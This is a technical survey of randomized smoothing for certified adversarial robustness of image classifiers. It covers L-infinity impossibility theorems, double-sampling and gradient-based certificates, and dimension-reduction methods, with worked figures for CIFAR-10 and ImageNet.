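An L-infinity attack of radius r toward a corner of the cube has Euclidean length r√d. Many of these corner directions are perpendicular to each other, so noise that is wide in only one of them is not enough. Blum and colleagues build a set of perpendicular corner directions by repeated doubling. They start with the number 1 and replace every vector v in the set with the two vectors (v, v) and (v, −v). After n rounds, this gives 2ⁿ perpendicular vectors, each with 2ⁿ entries that are either 1 or −1.

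For CIFAR-10, the largest power of two that fits is 2,048. Padding with zeros gives 2,048 perpendicular attacks, each changing 2,048 of the 3,072 pixel values by r. In general there are more than d/2 such attacks, and the noise must be wide in all these directions at once. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of the noise vector is at least the sum of its squared components in these directions. This gives the theorem for L-infinity:

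E‖z‖₂² ≥ (r²d²/800) × (1 − γ)/γ².

Dividing by d turns the left side into sigma², so the noise variance per pixel must grow in proportion to d, and sigma in proportion to √d.

Blum and colleagues show that putting nearly all the noise into a few unimportant pixels does not avoid the lower bound. They remove the noisiest pixel, apply the theorem to the rest, and repeat. An attacker can leave the removed pixels alone, so the smaller problem must satisfy the same condition. After 99% of the pixels are removed, the lower bound on sigma for the noisiest remaining pixel is still a tenth of the original bound.

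For independent noise, they also conclude that each pixel's distribution must be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian. This applies only if the same distribution must work at every image size. At any given d, Gaussian noise with a large enough sigma meets the condition.

### A worked example at 8/255

For CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the corner attack has an L2 length of 1.74. If the total variation distance can be at most 0.5, the theorem requires a sigma of at least 0.087. For Gaussian noise, Hayes gives the exact total variation distance after a shift of length a as 2Φ(a/(2 sigma)) − 1, so keeping it at or below 0.5 requires a sigma of at least 1.29. Uniform noise on a cube would need a sigma of about 40.

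The theorem thus rules out a noise that scales better than the Gaussian, but the best possible noise could still improve on the Gaussian by a factor of about 15. Networks classify far more accurately at low sigma, so a noise that needed even a fifth of the Gaussian's sigma would greatly improve L-infinity certification. The Gaussian is therefore optimal up to a constant, but the theorem does not show that it performs best on real images.

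The same calculation for ImageNet gives a minimum sigma of 0.61, compared with 9.0 for the Gaussian. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet networks at sigma = 1.0, so the theorem as published does not rule out useful certificates at 8/255 even on ImageNet.

Blum and colleagues write that they did not try to optimise their constants. They call Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d "almost an optimal random smoothing approach", but their proof that Gaussian noise suffices is also loose. In this example, the proof requires a sigma of 15.6, so their results show that the best achievable sigma lies between 0.087 and 15.6.

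### Whether growing noise ruins the image

Blum and colleagues argue that because pixel values are bounded, the required noise will eventually overwhelm the information in large images and leave only trivial classifiers. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) summarises the result in the same way. But the theorem limits only the noise, not how well a network can classify under it, and Yang and colleagues object that it is therefore only indirect evidence about the usefulness of smoothing.

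One of Blum and colleagues' own experiments supports this objection. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised sigma in proportion to √d, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. They trained a 110-layer residual network at each size, scaling up the training attacks by the same factor, and plotted certified accuracy against the L-infinity radius. The three curves were similar, which they take as support for a radius proportional to sigma/√d.

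The curves also show a case where noise growing as √d does no harm, as Cohen and colleagues predicted with their averaging argument. Enlarged images are an easy case because they contain no new detail. Still, the theorem requires noise to grow at the same rate that larger pictures of the same scene can tolerate. The experiment used only Gaussian noise, so it does not test the claim about all other distributions.

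In a separate experiment, Blum and colleagues reached the 62.6% certified accuracy at 2/255 that a referee cited against mixed-norm noise. They used Gaussian noise with sigma = 0.12 and a training method called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the loss when an L2 attack of length 0.435 changes the network's output on a noisy image. The best comparable model that Salman and colleagues had released, trained without extra data, had a lower certified accuracy of 60.8% but a higher plain accuracy, 82.1% compared with 78.8%.

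Blum and colleagues wanted to show that smoothing has difficulty reaching 70% even at this small radius. The result is weak evidence for a barrier specific to smoothing, because AD-CERT, which adds no noise, certified only 65.1% at the same radius six years later.

### Smoothing as an embedding

Yang and colleagues include accuracy in the theorem itself. They allow a separate noise distribution for every image, so that a defence could, for example, add more noise to some pictures than to others. Such a scheme counts as useful smoothing, with parameters ε, s and ℓ, if it meets two conditions:

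- **Robustness:** if any base classifier has a rho of at least 1/2 + s at one image, it has a rho of at least 1/2 at every image within distance ε.
- **Accuracy:** for any two images at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has probabilities at the two images that differ by at least ℓ.

Robustness requires the total variation distance between the noisy versions of two images to be small when the images are close, and accuracy requires it to be at least ℓ when they are far apart. A useful scheme must therefore map images to probability distributions in a way that roughly preserves distances. Mathematicians call such a map a low-distortion embedding and have long known that some norms have no such embedding.

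The obstacle is a property called cotype. Take n vectors x₁ to xₙ, give each a random sign and add them up. A norm has cotype 2 with constant C if the average length of the sum is always at least

(1/C) × √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²).

Total variation is half the L1 distance between densities, and L1 distances have cotype 2 with a constant that does not depend on the dimension. For the L-infinity norm, the constant is of order √d. For example, if each of d vectors changes a different pixel by 1, the square root of the sum of their squared norms is √d. But with any choice of signs, the sum of the vectors changes every pixel by exactly 1, so its L-infinity norm is 1.

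For smoothing, this means that if the noisy distributions register each single-pixel change, then some combination of all these changes must move them about √d times as far. That combination is a corner attack, which in the L-infinity norm is no larger than a change to one pixel. Keeping its effect small enough for robustness forces the radius down by √d. This explanation treats the map from images to distributions as if it were linear. Yang and colleagues cover the general case with known results on embeddings and obtain

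ε ≤ K × (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/√d,

provided that s/ℓ is below some constant c.

The bound holds even if the noise varies arbitrarily with the image. Kumar and colleagues had suggested input-dependent noise as a way around their own limit, but this theorem shows that it cannot improve the scaling for useful schemes. Súkeník and colleagues later proved that input-dependent smoothing also suffers from the curse of dimensionality, according to *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

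The theorem gives no number for CIFAR-10 because Yang and colleagues do not specify K or c. Without a value for c, we cannot tell whether the theorem applies in the reference setting, where s is 0.49. The bound is also loose for hard images. When rho is close to one half, the Gaussian's radius is proportional to s, so dividing s by 100 divides the radius by 100 but the bound by only 3.2. In the journal version of their paper, Blum and colleagues point out that the bound's dependence on anything other than the dimension is unclear, whereas their own theorem includes the noise variance and the score gap.

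The accuracy condition is quite demanding for the L-infinity norm, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild because the base classifier that tells the two images apart can be completely arbitrary. Two images are at distance 1 if one pixel differs by the full range from black to full brightness, even if all the others are identical. A useful scheme must therefore leave every single-pixel change of this size detectable after smoothing. Under Gaussian noise, the total variation distance for such a change is 0.68 at sigma = 0.5 and 0.11 at sigma = 3.5, and it tends to zero as sigma grows.

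A large image can remain easy to classify under noise that hides changes to any individual pixel, as the averaging argument shows. The theorem excludes such noise by definition, and its proof needs the exclusion because single-pixel changes make the cotype constant of the L-infinity norm large. The theorem is best read as a limit on the radius at a bounded noise level, like the theorem of Blum and colleagues.

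### Symmetric noise and random directions

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, cover every continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero, and give an explicit constant. They prove that the certified L2 radius is below

(5/√d) × R,

where R is, up to a tiny correction, the L2 length that the noise vector stays below with probability rho. The proof uses a base classifier whose correct region is a piece of a ball with one flat side, and an attack perpendicular to that side. In high dimensions almost all of a ball lies close to any flat plane through its centre, so a short shift is enough.

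At a fixed sigma, R grows as √d, which cancels the bound's 1/√d factor, so the bound is consistent with Gaussian smoothing certifying the same L2 radius at any image size. Xia and colleagues describe the bound as shrinking at a rate of 1/√d, and it does in their plot, but there they set sigma to 1/√d.

For noise with spherical level sets, Wu and colleagues extend the result to L-infinity, where the bound becomes 5R/d. In the reference setting this is 0.046, or 11.8/255, about 2.2 times the Gaussian's radius. The bound hardly changes with rho, but the Gaussian's radius is much smaller at rho = 0.6, where the bound is 20 times that radius. They report that the certified L2 radii on real data are only slightly below their bounds.

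Hayes's negative result applies only to one certification method, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a better method could in principle avoid it, although the result is often listed with these theorems. For attacks bounded in Lp norm, where p is even and greater than 2, Hayes's formula always contains the attack's squared L2 norm, which can be as large as d^(1−2/p) times its squared Lp norm. This gives the same scaling with d as the impossibility theorems.

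### Closing the constant-factor gap

Most of the factor of 15 in the CIFAR-10 example comes from the proof, and standard tools remove that part. At a total variation distance of 0.5, the Chebyshev bound alone is stronger than the combined bound. CIFAR-10 has a complete set of 3,072 perpendicular corners, built by doubling a known 12 × 12 pattern eight times. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a better bound on the mean square in one direction, a²(1 − γ)/(4γ). Each row of the table adds one improvement to the row above it.

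| Argument | Smallest possible sigma at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Theorem as published | 0.087 |
| Chebyshev bound alone | 0.22 |
| All 3,072 perpendicular corners | 0.43 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz instead of Chebyshev | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise, for comparison | 1.29 |

This leaves a factor of 1.5 for any noise distribution whatsoever.

For ordinary noises, even this factor disappears. If we give each coordinate of a noise vector a random sign and add the results, the sum is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, unless a few coordinates dominate. Its standard deviation is the vector's L2 length. With thousands of coordinates, that length is very close to sigma√d for Gaussian, Laplace, uniform, exponential and mixed-norm noise. Averaged over all sign patterns, the sum therefore has approximately the same distribution under all of these noises.

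A base classifier can add up the pixels with a fixed sign pattern and compare the sum with a threshold. If the threshold is sigma√d × Φ⁻¹(rho), the average error probability over all patterns is 1 − rho, so at least one pattern has an error probability no higher than that. If the noise is symmetric about zero, a corner attack in this pattern defeats the classifier at the Gaussian's certified radius, just as for the plain sum of the pixels. At equal sigma and rho, no probability-only certificate for any noise of this type can exceed this radius by more than a negligible amount. The argument also covers noise with Wulff crystal level sets at high rho, where the theorem of Yang and colleagues does not apply, as long as the length of the noise vector is nearly constant.

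The limit is slightly higher for noise whose length varies widely. It is unchanged up to a rho of about 0.88, but rises to 1.75 times the Gaussian's radius at 0.99. If a few coordinates may also dominate, Chebyshev's inequality still limits any symmetric noise to three times the Gaussian's radius at a rho of 0.99. No known noise takes advantage of these higher limits. Such noise would have to be very weak on most draws or on most pixels, which makes small shifts easy to detect.

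### What the limits assume

All the impossibility theorems concern probability-only certificates. Yang and colleagues state theirs for two classes and leave open whether an equally strong limit holds for smoothing designed for many classes. Their theorem still covers current certificates, because these consider only the two most likely classes.

The worst case in each proof is a base classifier that no one would train. It answers at random depending on a region, accepts only a piece of a ball, or adds up thousands of pixels with arbitrary signs. A defender who can exclude such classifiers in advance is not bound by the limits. Xia and colleagues exclude them by splitting the image into two interleaved half-size images, each with its own classifier, and adding their class probabilities. Neither classifier can depend on the sum of all the pixels. If both reach the same rho, the certified L2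 radius grows by a factor of √2, and the L-infinity radius in the reference setting rises from 5.4/255 to 7.6/255. However, each classifier receives only half of the pixels, which makes the same rho harder to reach.

Blum and colleagues also suggest reducing the dimension of the images before smoothing, for example with principal component analysis. This may help less than one would expect from the lower dimension, because the leading component of natural photographs is roughly their overall brightness, and a corner attack that brightens every pixel keeps almost all of its L2 length in that direction.

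*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the collected results as an "ℓ∞ barrier" intrinsic to randomized smoothing. Ettedgui and colleagues disagree and attribute the limits to certificates that query the network under a single noise distribution. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that the limits do not apply to certificates that also use the derivatives of the smoothed class probabilities.

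## Certificates that use more than the class probability

A certificate can rule out some of the unrealistic base classifiers behind the L-infinity limits if it uses more than rho. For example, it could use how often the network is right under a second kind of noise, or how rho changes as the image is perturbed. This might also affect which noise works best, because the Gaussian's lead depends on the worst-case classifier for each noise.

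### A second noise distribution

Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed the best-developed method of this kind in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier still uses a single smoothing distribution. The second distribution serves only to certify its answers:

1. Run the base classifier on 50,000 noisy copies from the smoothing distribution and 50,000 from the second one, and compute confidence bounds for the probability of the correct class under each.
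2. For a trial radius, find the base classifier that fits both probabilities and is least likely to be correct after the attack. A generalised form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives this classifier, with one Lagrange multiplier for each probability.
3. Repeat with other radii until the largest one that still leaves the correct class a majority is found.

The last two steps take a few seconds per image, compared with about 200 seconds for the sampling on ImageNet.

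The second distribution can be a copy of the first with noise vectors longer than some length T removed. The class probability under it is then how often the network is right when the noise is short. Suppose rho is 0.75, with the network right on 99% of the shorter half of the noise vectors and 51% of the longer half. Rho alone certifies an L2 radius of 0.67 sigma. But an attack hardly changes the length of a noise vector, so short vectors stay short, and the worst classifier has to use a separate half-space for each half. If we treat the halves as equally wide, its error rate reaches one half only when the attack has an L2 size of 1.18 sigma, where 1.18 is the average of Φ⁻¹(0.99) and Φ⁻¹(0.51).

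Plain Gaussian noise offers little to gain here because its length varies by only 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet, so a network should be about equally accurate on the shorter and longer halves. Li and colleagues therefore smooth with noise whose length varies much more. They use the spherical noise that Zhang and colleagues designed to avoid the thin shell. Its density is proportional to a Gaussian density times ‖z‖₂^(−k), and Li and colleagues set k close to its upper limit, at d − 12 on CIFAR-10 and d − 8 on ImageNet. They call this a generalized Gaussian, but it is called centre-weighted noise here to avoid confusion with the independent noises discussed earlier. At equal sigma, its length varies by 21% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet.

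With the ordinary certificate, centre-weighted noise on CIFAR-10 gives a radius about 5% smaller than Gaussian noise does at rho = 0.99, because the short noise vectors hide an attack less well. Double sampling must more than make up this loss to improve on the Gaussian.

### A radius that grows with the square root of d

The main theorem of *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* concerns networks that make no errors at all on short noise. Its concentration condition fixes a share of the Gaussian noise vectors, say the shorter half, and requires the base classifier to be correct on every vector of that length or less, except for a set of probability zero. Under this condition, centre-weighted noise with k between d − 30 and d has a certified L2 radius of at least

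0.02 × sigma × √d

once d is large enough. Dividing by √d gives an L-infinity radius of 0.02 sigma, which does not shrink as images grow. At sigma = 0.5 this is 2.6/255. The Gaussian's ordinary radius at rho = 0.99 is 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8/255 on ImageNet, so the theorem promises an improvement on large images only.

The factor of √d comes from the skewed distribution of the noise's squared length. The condition makes the network correct inside a ball whose radius is about sigma√d for large d. Nearly every noise vector is almost perpendicular to the attack, so an attack of length r adds r² to the noise vector's squared length. For centre-weighted noise on ImageNet, the median squared length is 8% below the mean, which is sigma²d. At least half of the attacked vectors therefore stay inside the ball until r² reaches 8% of sigma²d, or r reaches 0.29 × sigma√d. The coefficient 0.29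 is far above the theorem's 0.02 because the proof uses loose inequalities and covers a range of k. At sigma = 0.5, this value of r corresponds to an L-infinity radius of 36/255.

Gaussian noise has almost no gap between median and mean. Li and colleagues prove that if k does not grow with d, no certification method can reach a radius of c√d for any fixed c, because some classifiers have a smaller true radius. This includes the plain Gaussian, where k = 0. They present this result as evidence for centre-weighted noise.

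The contrast is weaker at real image sizes than the growth rates suggest. A classifier that is correct inside the ball holding 99% of Gaussian noise and wrong outside it has a true L2 radius of about 1.8 × sigma × d^(1/4) when smoothed with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 that is 13.6 sigma, compared with 2.3 sigma from rho alone. Centre-weighted noise raises it to 18.8 sigma. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 would therefore come from knowing that the region where the classifier is correct is a ball, and less from changing the noise. The noise matters more on ImageNet, where the radius is 36 sigma with Gaussian noise and 117 sigma with centre-weighted noise.

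### Why the condition fails in practice

Real networks cannot satisfy the concentration condition exactly at the usual noise levels. At sigma = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the ball has a radius of about 28. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated images are typically about 20 apart. A network that made no errors in the ball around an image of a cat would have to label most other images in the data set as cats.

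To test the condition, Li and colleagues took one of Salman and colleagues' ImageNet networks and 89 images that it classified correctly without noise. They drew 1,000 random noise vectors at each of a series of lengths for each image. For most images, the network was almost always right up to some length and almost always wrong beyond it, so the region where it is right looks like a ball. But random vectors in 150,528 dimensions almost never point toward another image or toward the nearest decision boundary, so the test cannot show that the ball is free of errors.

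Sampling has the same weakness. If the network is right on all 50,000 short noise vectors, the confidence bound on that probability is 0.99985. This bound is consistent with a classifier that errs whenever the noise reaches more than 3.6 sigma in the direction of the attack. An attack of length 3.6 sigma then pushes half of the noise past that point, and the classifier can make the remaining errors that rho allows on the long vectors. So with 50,000 samples the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.6 sigma, whatever the dimension. The ordinary certificate with 100,000 samples is limited to 3.8 sigma. Certifying the theorem's 0.02 × sigma√d on ImageNet, which is 7.8 sigma, would take more than 10¹⁵ samples per image.

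In simulations by Li and colleagues, sampling error quickly suppresses the growth of the certified radius with √d, though double sampling still gives a larger radius than the ordinary certificate for the same noise. The theorem shows that the impossibility results do not apply to certificates that use more information than the class probability, but it does not offer a practical way to certify large L-infinity radii.

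### The measured gains

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* reports only L2 radii in its experiments, and the table below converts them to L-infinity. The method can in principle handle noise built for L-infinity by estimating the needed quantities from samples. Li and colleagues did not try this, because they consider a converted L2 certificate the best available for L-infinity, citing Yang and colleagues.

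They trained networks on centre-weighted noise and certified 1,000 test images per data set, using the same 100,000 samples per image for both certificates. The table shows their results for consistency training, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on noisy copies of an image. The last column gives Salman and colleagues' 2019 results for plain Gaussian noise and the ordinary certificate, without extra data on CIFAR-10.

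| Data | L-infinity radius | Centre-weighted, ordinary certificate | Centre-weighted, double sampling | Plain Gaussian, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3/255 | 50.9% | 52.5% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1/255 | 16.4% | 17.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet | 1.0/255 | 25.6% | 28.1% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet | 2.0/255 | 8.5% | 10.4% | about 20% |

Double sampling raises certified accuracy in nearly every setting, by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 5 on ImageNet, but the older Gaussian classifiers are still well ahead. Part of their lead comes from adversarial training, which Li and colleagues left out, partly because it is slow. They concede that plain Gaussian noise with strong training and the ordinary certificate does as well as their method or slightly better.

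When Li and colleagues smoothed Salman and colleagues' ImageNet networks with centre-weighted noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radii. But these networks had been trained on plain Gaussian noise, so the ordinary certificate started from a poor rho. Training on the centre-weighted noise raised the ordinary radii, and most of the gain from double sampling disappeared. Li and colleagues found that this training also made the networks less concentrated, and they suggest that a training method designed for double sampling could do better.

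A replication, *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023), mostly reproduced the CIFAR-10 figures to within about two percentage points. One exception was a network trained with SmoothMix, which mixes images with their adversarial versions. At sigma = 0.25 and an L2 radius of 0.25, the replication certified 60.5% of images with double sampling. The original had reported 64.7% with double sampling and 63.9% with the ordinary certificate. Differences this large between training runs exceed many of the reported gains.

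### Which exponent did best

Shu and colleagues replaced the squared length in the exponential factor of centre-weighted noise with ‖z‖₂^η, varied η, and certified the results with double sampling. In theory, small exponents are better. If the concentration condition holds, noise with η ≤ 1 satisfies the same bound of 0.02σ√d, and the exact constant grows as η falls for most values of k they checked.

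On real networks, the order reversed. The table gives the ImageNet results at L2 radii of 1.5 and 3.25. It also shows how much the length of the noise vector varies between draws, which follows from the densities.

| Noise | Variation in length | Certified at 1.0/255 | Certified at 2.1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-weighted, η = 0.25 | 76% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Centre-weighted, η = 0.5 | 51% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
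| Centre-weighted, η = 1 | 35% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Centre-weighted, η = 2 (original) | 25% | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| Centre-weighted, η = 4 | 19% | 23.9% | 6.8% |
| Centre-weighted, η = 8 | 15% | 24.6% | 8.6% |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.2% | 26.9% | 10.1% |

The improvement from 2.2% to 8.6% is the largest that Shu and colleagues report over the original method. The exponent of 8 probably helps because it makes the noise more like a thin shell. Gaussian noise is almost exactly a thin shell and does better still, certifying at least as many images as η = 8 at every radius in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables. It does so even though all the networks were trained on centre-weighted noise with η = 2.

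The exponent η made almost no difference without the centre-weighting factor. When the factor was included, the benefit of double sampling over the ordinary certificate shrank as η grew. Shu and colleagues conclude that centre-weighted noise is unlikely to replace the plain Gaussian family, with or without double sampling.

### Gradients of the smoothed classifier

A certificate can use the gradient of rho instead of a second noise distribution. The gradient measures how fast rho changes as the image moves in each direction. For Gaussian noise, computing it requires no access to the network's internals, because it equals the average noise vector over all draws, with the vector counted as zero when the network answers incorrectly, divided by sigma².

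The worst-case classifier for a given rho is a half-space, which has the largest gradient possible at that rho. If the measured gradient is smaller, the network cannot be a half-space. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the worst case for the smaller gradient. The correct region is then a slab between two parallel boundaries, and errors beyond the far boundary partly cancel the gradient. Mohapatra and colleagues independently found the same L2 certificate.

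The slab limits how much the gradient can help. Even with a gradient of zero, the errors can split between two opposite sides of the image instead of spreading evenly around it, so at high rho the radius is about what the ordinary certificate would give with half as many errors. In the reference setting, the L-infinity radius rises from 5.4/255 to 5.9/255. The relative gain is larger on hard images, such as those with rho = 0.6, where the radius rises from 0.6/255 to 1.6/255. Levine and colleagues call this limit a fundamental negative result because the certificate is tight, so the same two numbers can't give a larger radius.

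For L-infinity attacks there is a second source of gain. Mohapatra and colleagues show that the worst attack is the corner of the L-infinity ball whose signs oppose the gradient. How directly this corner points against the gradient depends on the gradient's L1 norm. If the gradient has its maximum size, the network must be a half-space, and the certificate gives the exact L-infinity radius instead of the L2 radius divided by √d. In the reference setting, this exact radius would be 6.7/255 if the gradient's entries were distributed like Gaussian draws.

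The L1 norm is hard to measure because small sampling errors in thousands of coordinates add up. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that measuring the full gradient takes about 10 billion samples on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet, and the number needed for the L1 norm also grows in proportion to d. The L2 norm takes far fewer samples to estimate, so in practice they use the L2 radius divided by √d instead, which the gradient improves only marginally.

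To show what is possible, they also certified CIFAR-10 images for L-infinity using the networks of Cohen and colleagues and 4 million samples per image, 40 times the usual number. Certified accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary Gaussian certificate, but they show the difference only in a plot. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, sampling would take ten minutes per image.

Levine and colleagues propose Gaussian dipole smoothing, a variant that requires less computation and whose sample requirement does not explicitly depend on d. It slightly improved L2 certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

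Both groups derive their formulas only for Gaussian noise, so these methods do not help other noises close the gap with it. The Gaussian also suits these methods because, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove, all the derivatives at one image together determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere, so a certificate could in principle be exact. Their proof that the derivatives exist requires a smooth density, which uniform noise lacks.

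### Many noises, and whether cubes could benefit

Ettedgui and colleagues extend this approach from a second noise to any number of extra noises. They use the extra noises only to gather information, so the smoothed classifier's accuracy does not drop. In theory, with enough noises, the certified radius can get as close as desired to the true radius. One way is to cover the space with a grid of small cubes and measure the network on each cube, but the number of cubes grows exponentially with d. Prior knowledge about the shape of the decision boundary can reduce that number drastically.

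They analyse uniform noise on an L2 ball. For a classifier whose correct region is a wide cone, they show that a certificate based on a single noise distribution can be close to worthless in high dimensions, even though the smoothed classifier is almost always right after the attack. They also test for this gap in three CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues had trained on uniform noise. Wherever the ordinary certificate is exact, a slight increase in the noise radius must lower the probability of the correct class. That probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificate is too cautious on those images, though the test does not measure by how much.

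Extra information would seem to help most for noise with cubic level sets. Its certificates are tiny because they must hold even for classifiers that react when a few pixels fall just outside the cube. None of these papers tries to exclude such classifiers, and measuring class probabilities under a second noise would not be enough to close the gap.

In the reference setting, an attack as large as the Gaussian's certified radius, 5.4/255, pushes about 37 pixels beyond the limit of uniform noise, all in the direction of the attack. A classifier could err only when at least 37 pixels lie beyond the limit, all on the attack's side. Such a classifier would never err under the original noise but would err on about half of the attacked copies. Sampling with a second noise, drawn without knowledge of the attack, would reveal these errors only if 37 independent signs matched the attack's pattern.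 Averaged over all patterns, the chance of that is less than one in 10¹¹. A certificate for uniform noise would therefore require information about the network that such sampling cannot provide.

### Fewer dimensions

A defender can also build the network to first project each image onto a small set of directions, so that only the part of an attack that survives the projection matters. The certified L-infinity radius is then the certified L2 radius divided by the greatest L2 length that an attack of L-infinity size 1 can have after projection. As with principal component analysis, this length is still √d if the projection preserves an equal brightening of every pixel. Such a projection improves only rho, by removing most of the noise before classification.

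Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) use Gaussian smoothing with projections of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness via Robust Low Rank Representations*. They compute an upper bound on the length that survives projection instead of assuming √d. However, their improved L-infinity guarantees apply to bounded changes in each coefficient of the representation, not each pixel, so they are not comparable with the radii above. Li and colleagues classify the method as one that needs a particular model structure.

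In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi smooth in the projected space and compare methods by the volume of the region they certify. Their certified regions are many orders of magnitude larger by volume than earlier ones. However, volume is a poor measure of L-infinity robustness, because the certified region extends very far in the thousands of directions that the projection discards, while the L-infinity radius depends on the worst corner of the L-infinity ball.

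The dual smoothing of Xia and colleagues, described earlier, also uses Gaussian noise. Each of its two half-image classifiers needs a rho of only 0.95 to match the radius of one full-image classifier at 0.99. If a classifier simply added up pixels, its rho would fall from 0.99 to 0.95 when it saw half as many, so the method would gain nothing. The method helps only if neighbouring pixels are similar enough that half of them carry more than half of the information.

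*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu et al., 2024) is designed for L-infinity attackers and also uses Gaussian noise. It classifies an image in two steps. First, a network uses a very noisy copy of the image to choose a mask that marks the regions worth keeping. The method then adds fresh, weaker noise to the masked image and classifies the result. An attacker who can change every pixel by r can move the full image by r√d in L2, but can move an image with a tenth of its pixels left by only r√(d/10). If the two steps equally split the protection that a single step would give at sigma = 0.5, the first needs a sigma of 0.71 and the second needs only 0.22 on the remaining tenth of the pixels.

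The certificate must also account for the attacker's influence on the mask. Lyu and colleagues do this with a composition theorem from differential privacy, which treats the two looks as two releases of noisy data about the same image. On ImageNet, the method raised certified accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points over ordinary Gaussian smoothing.
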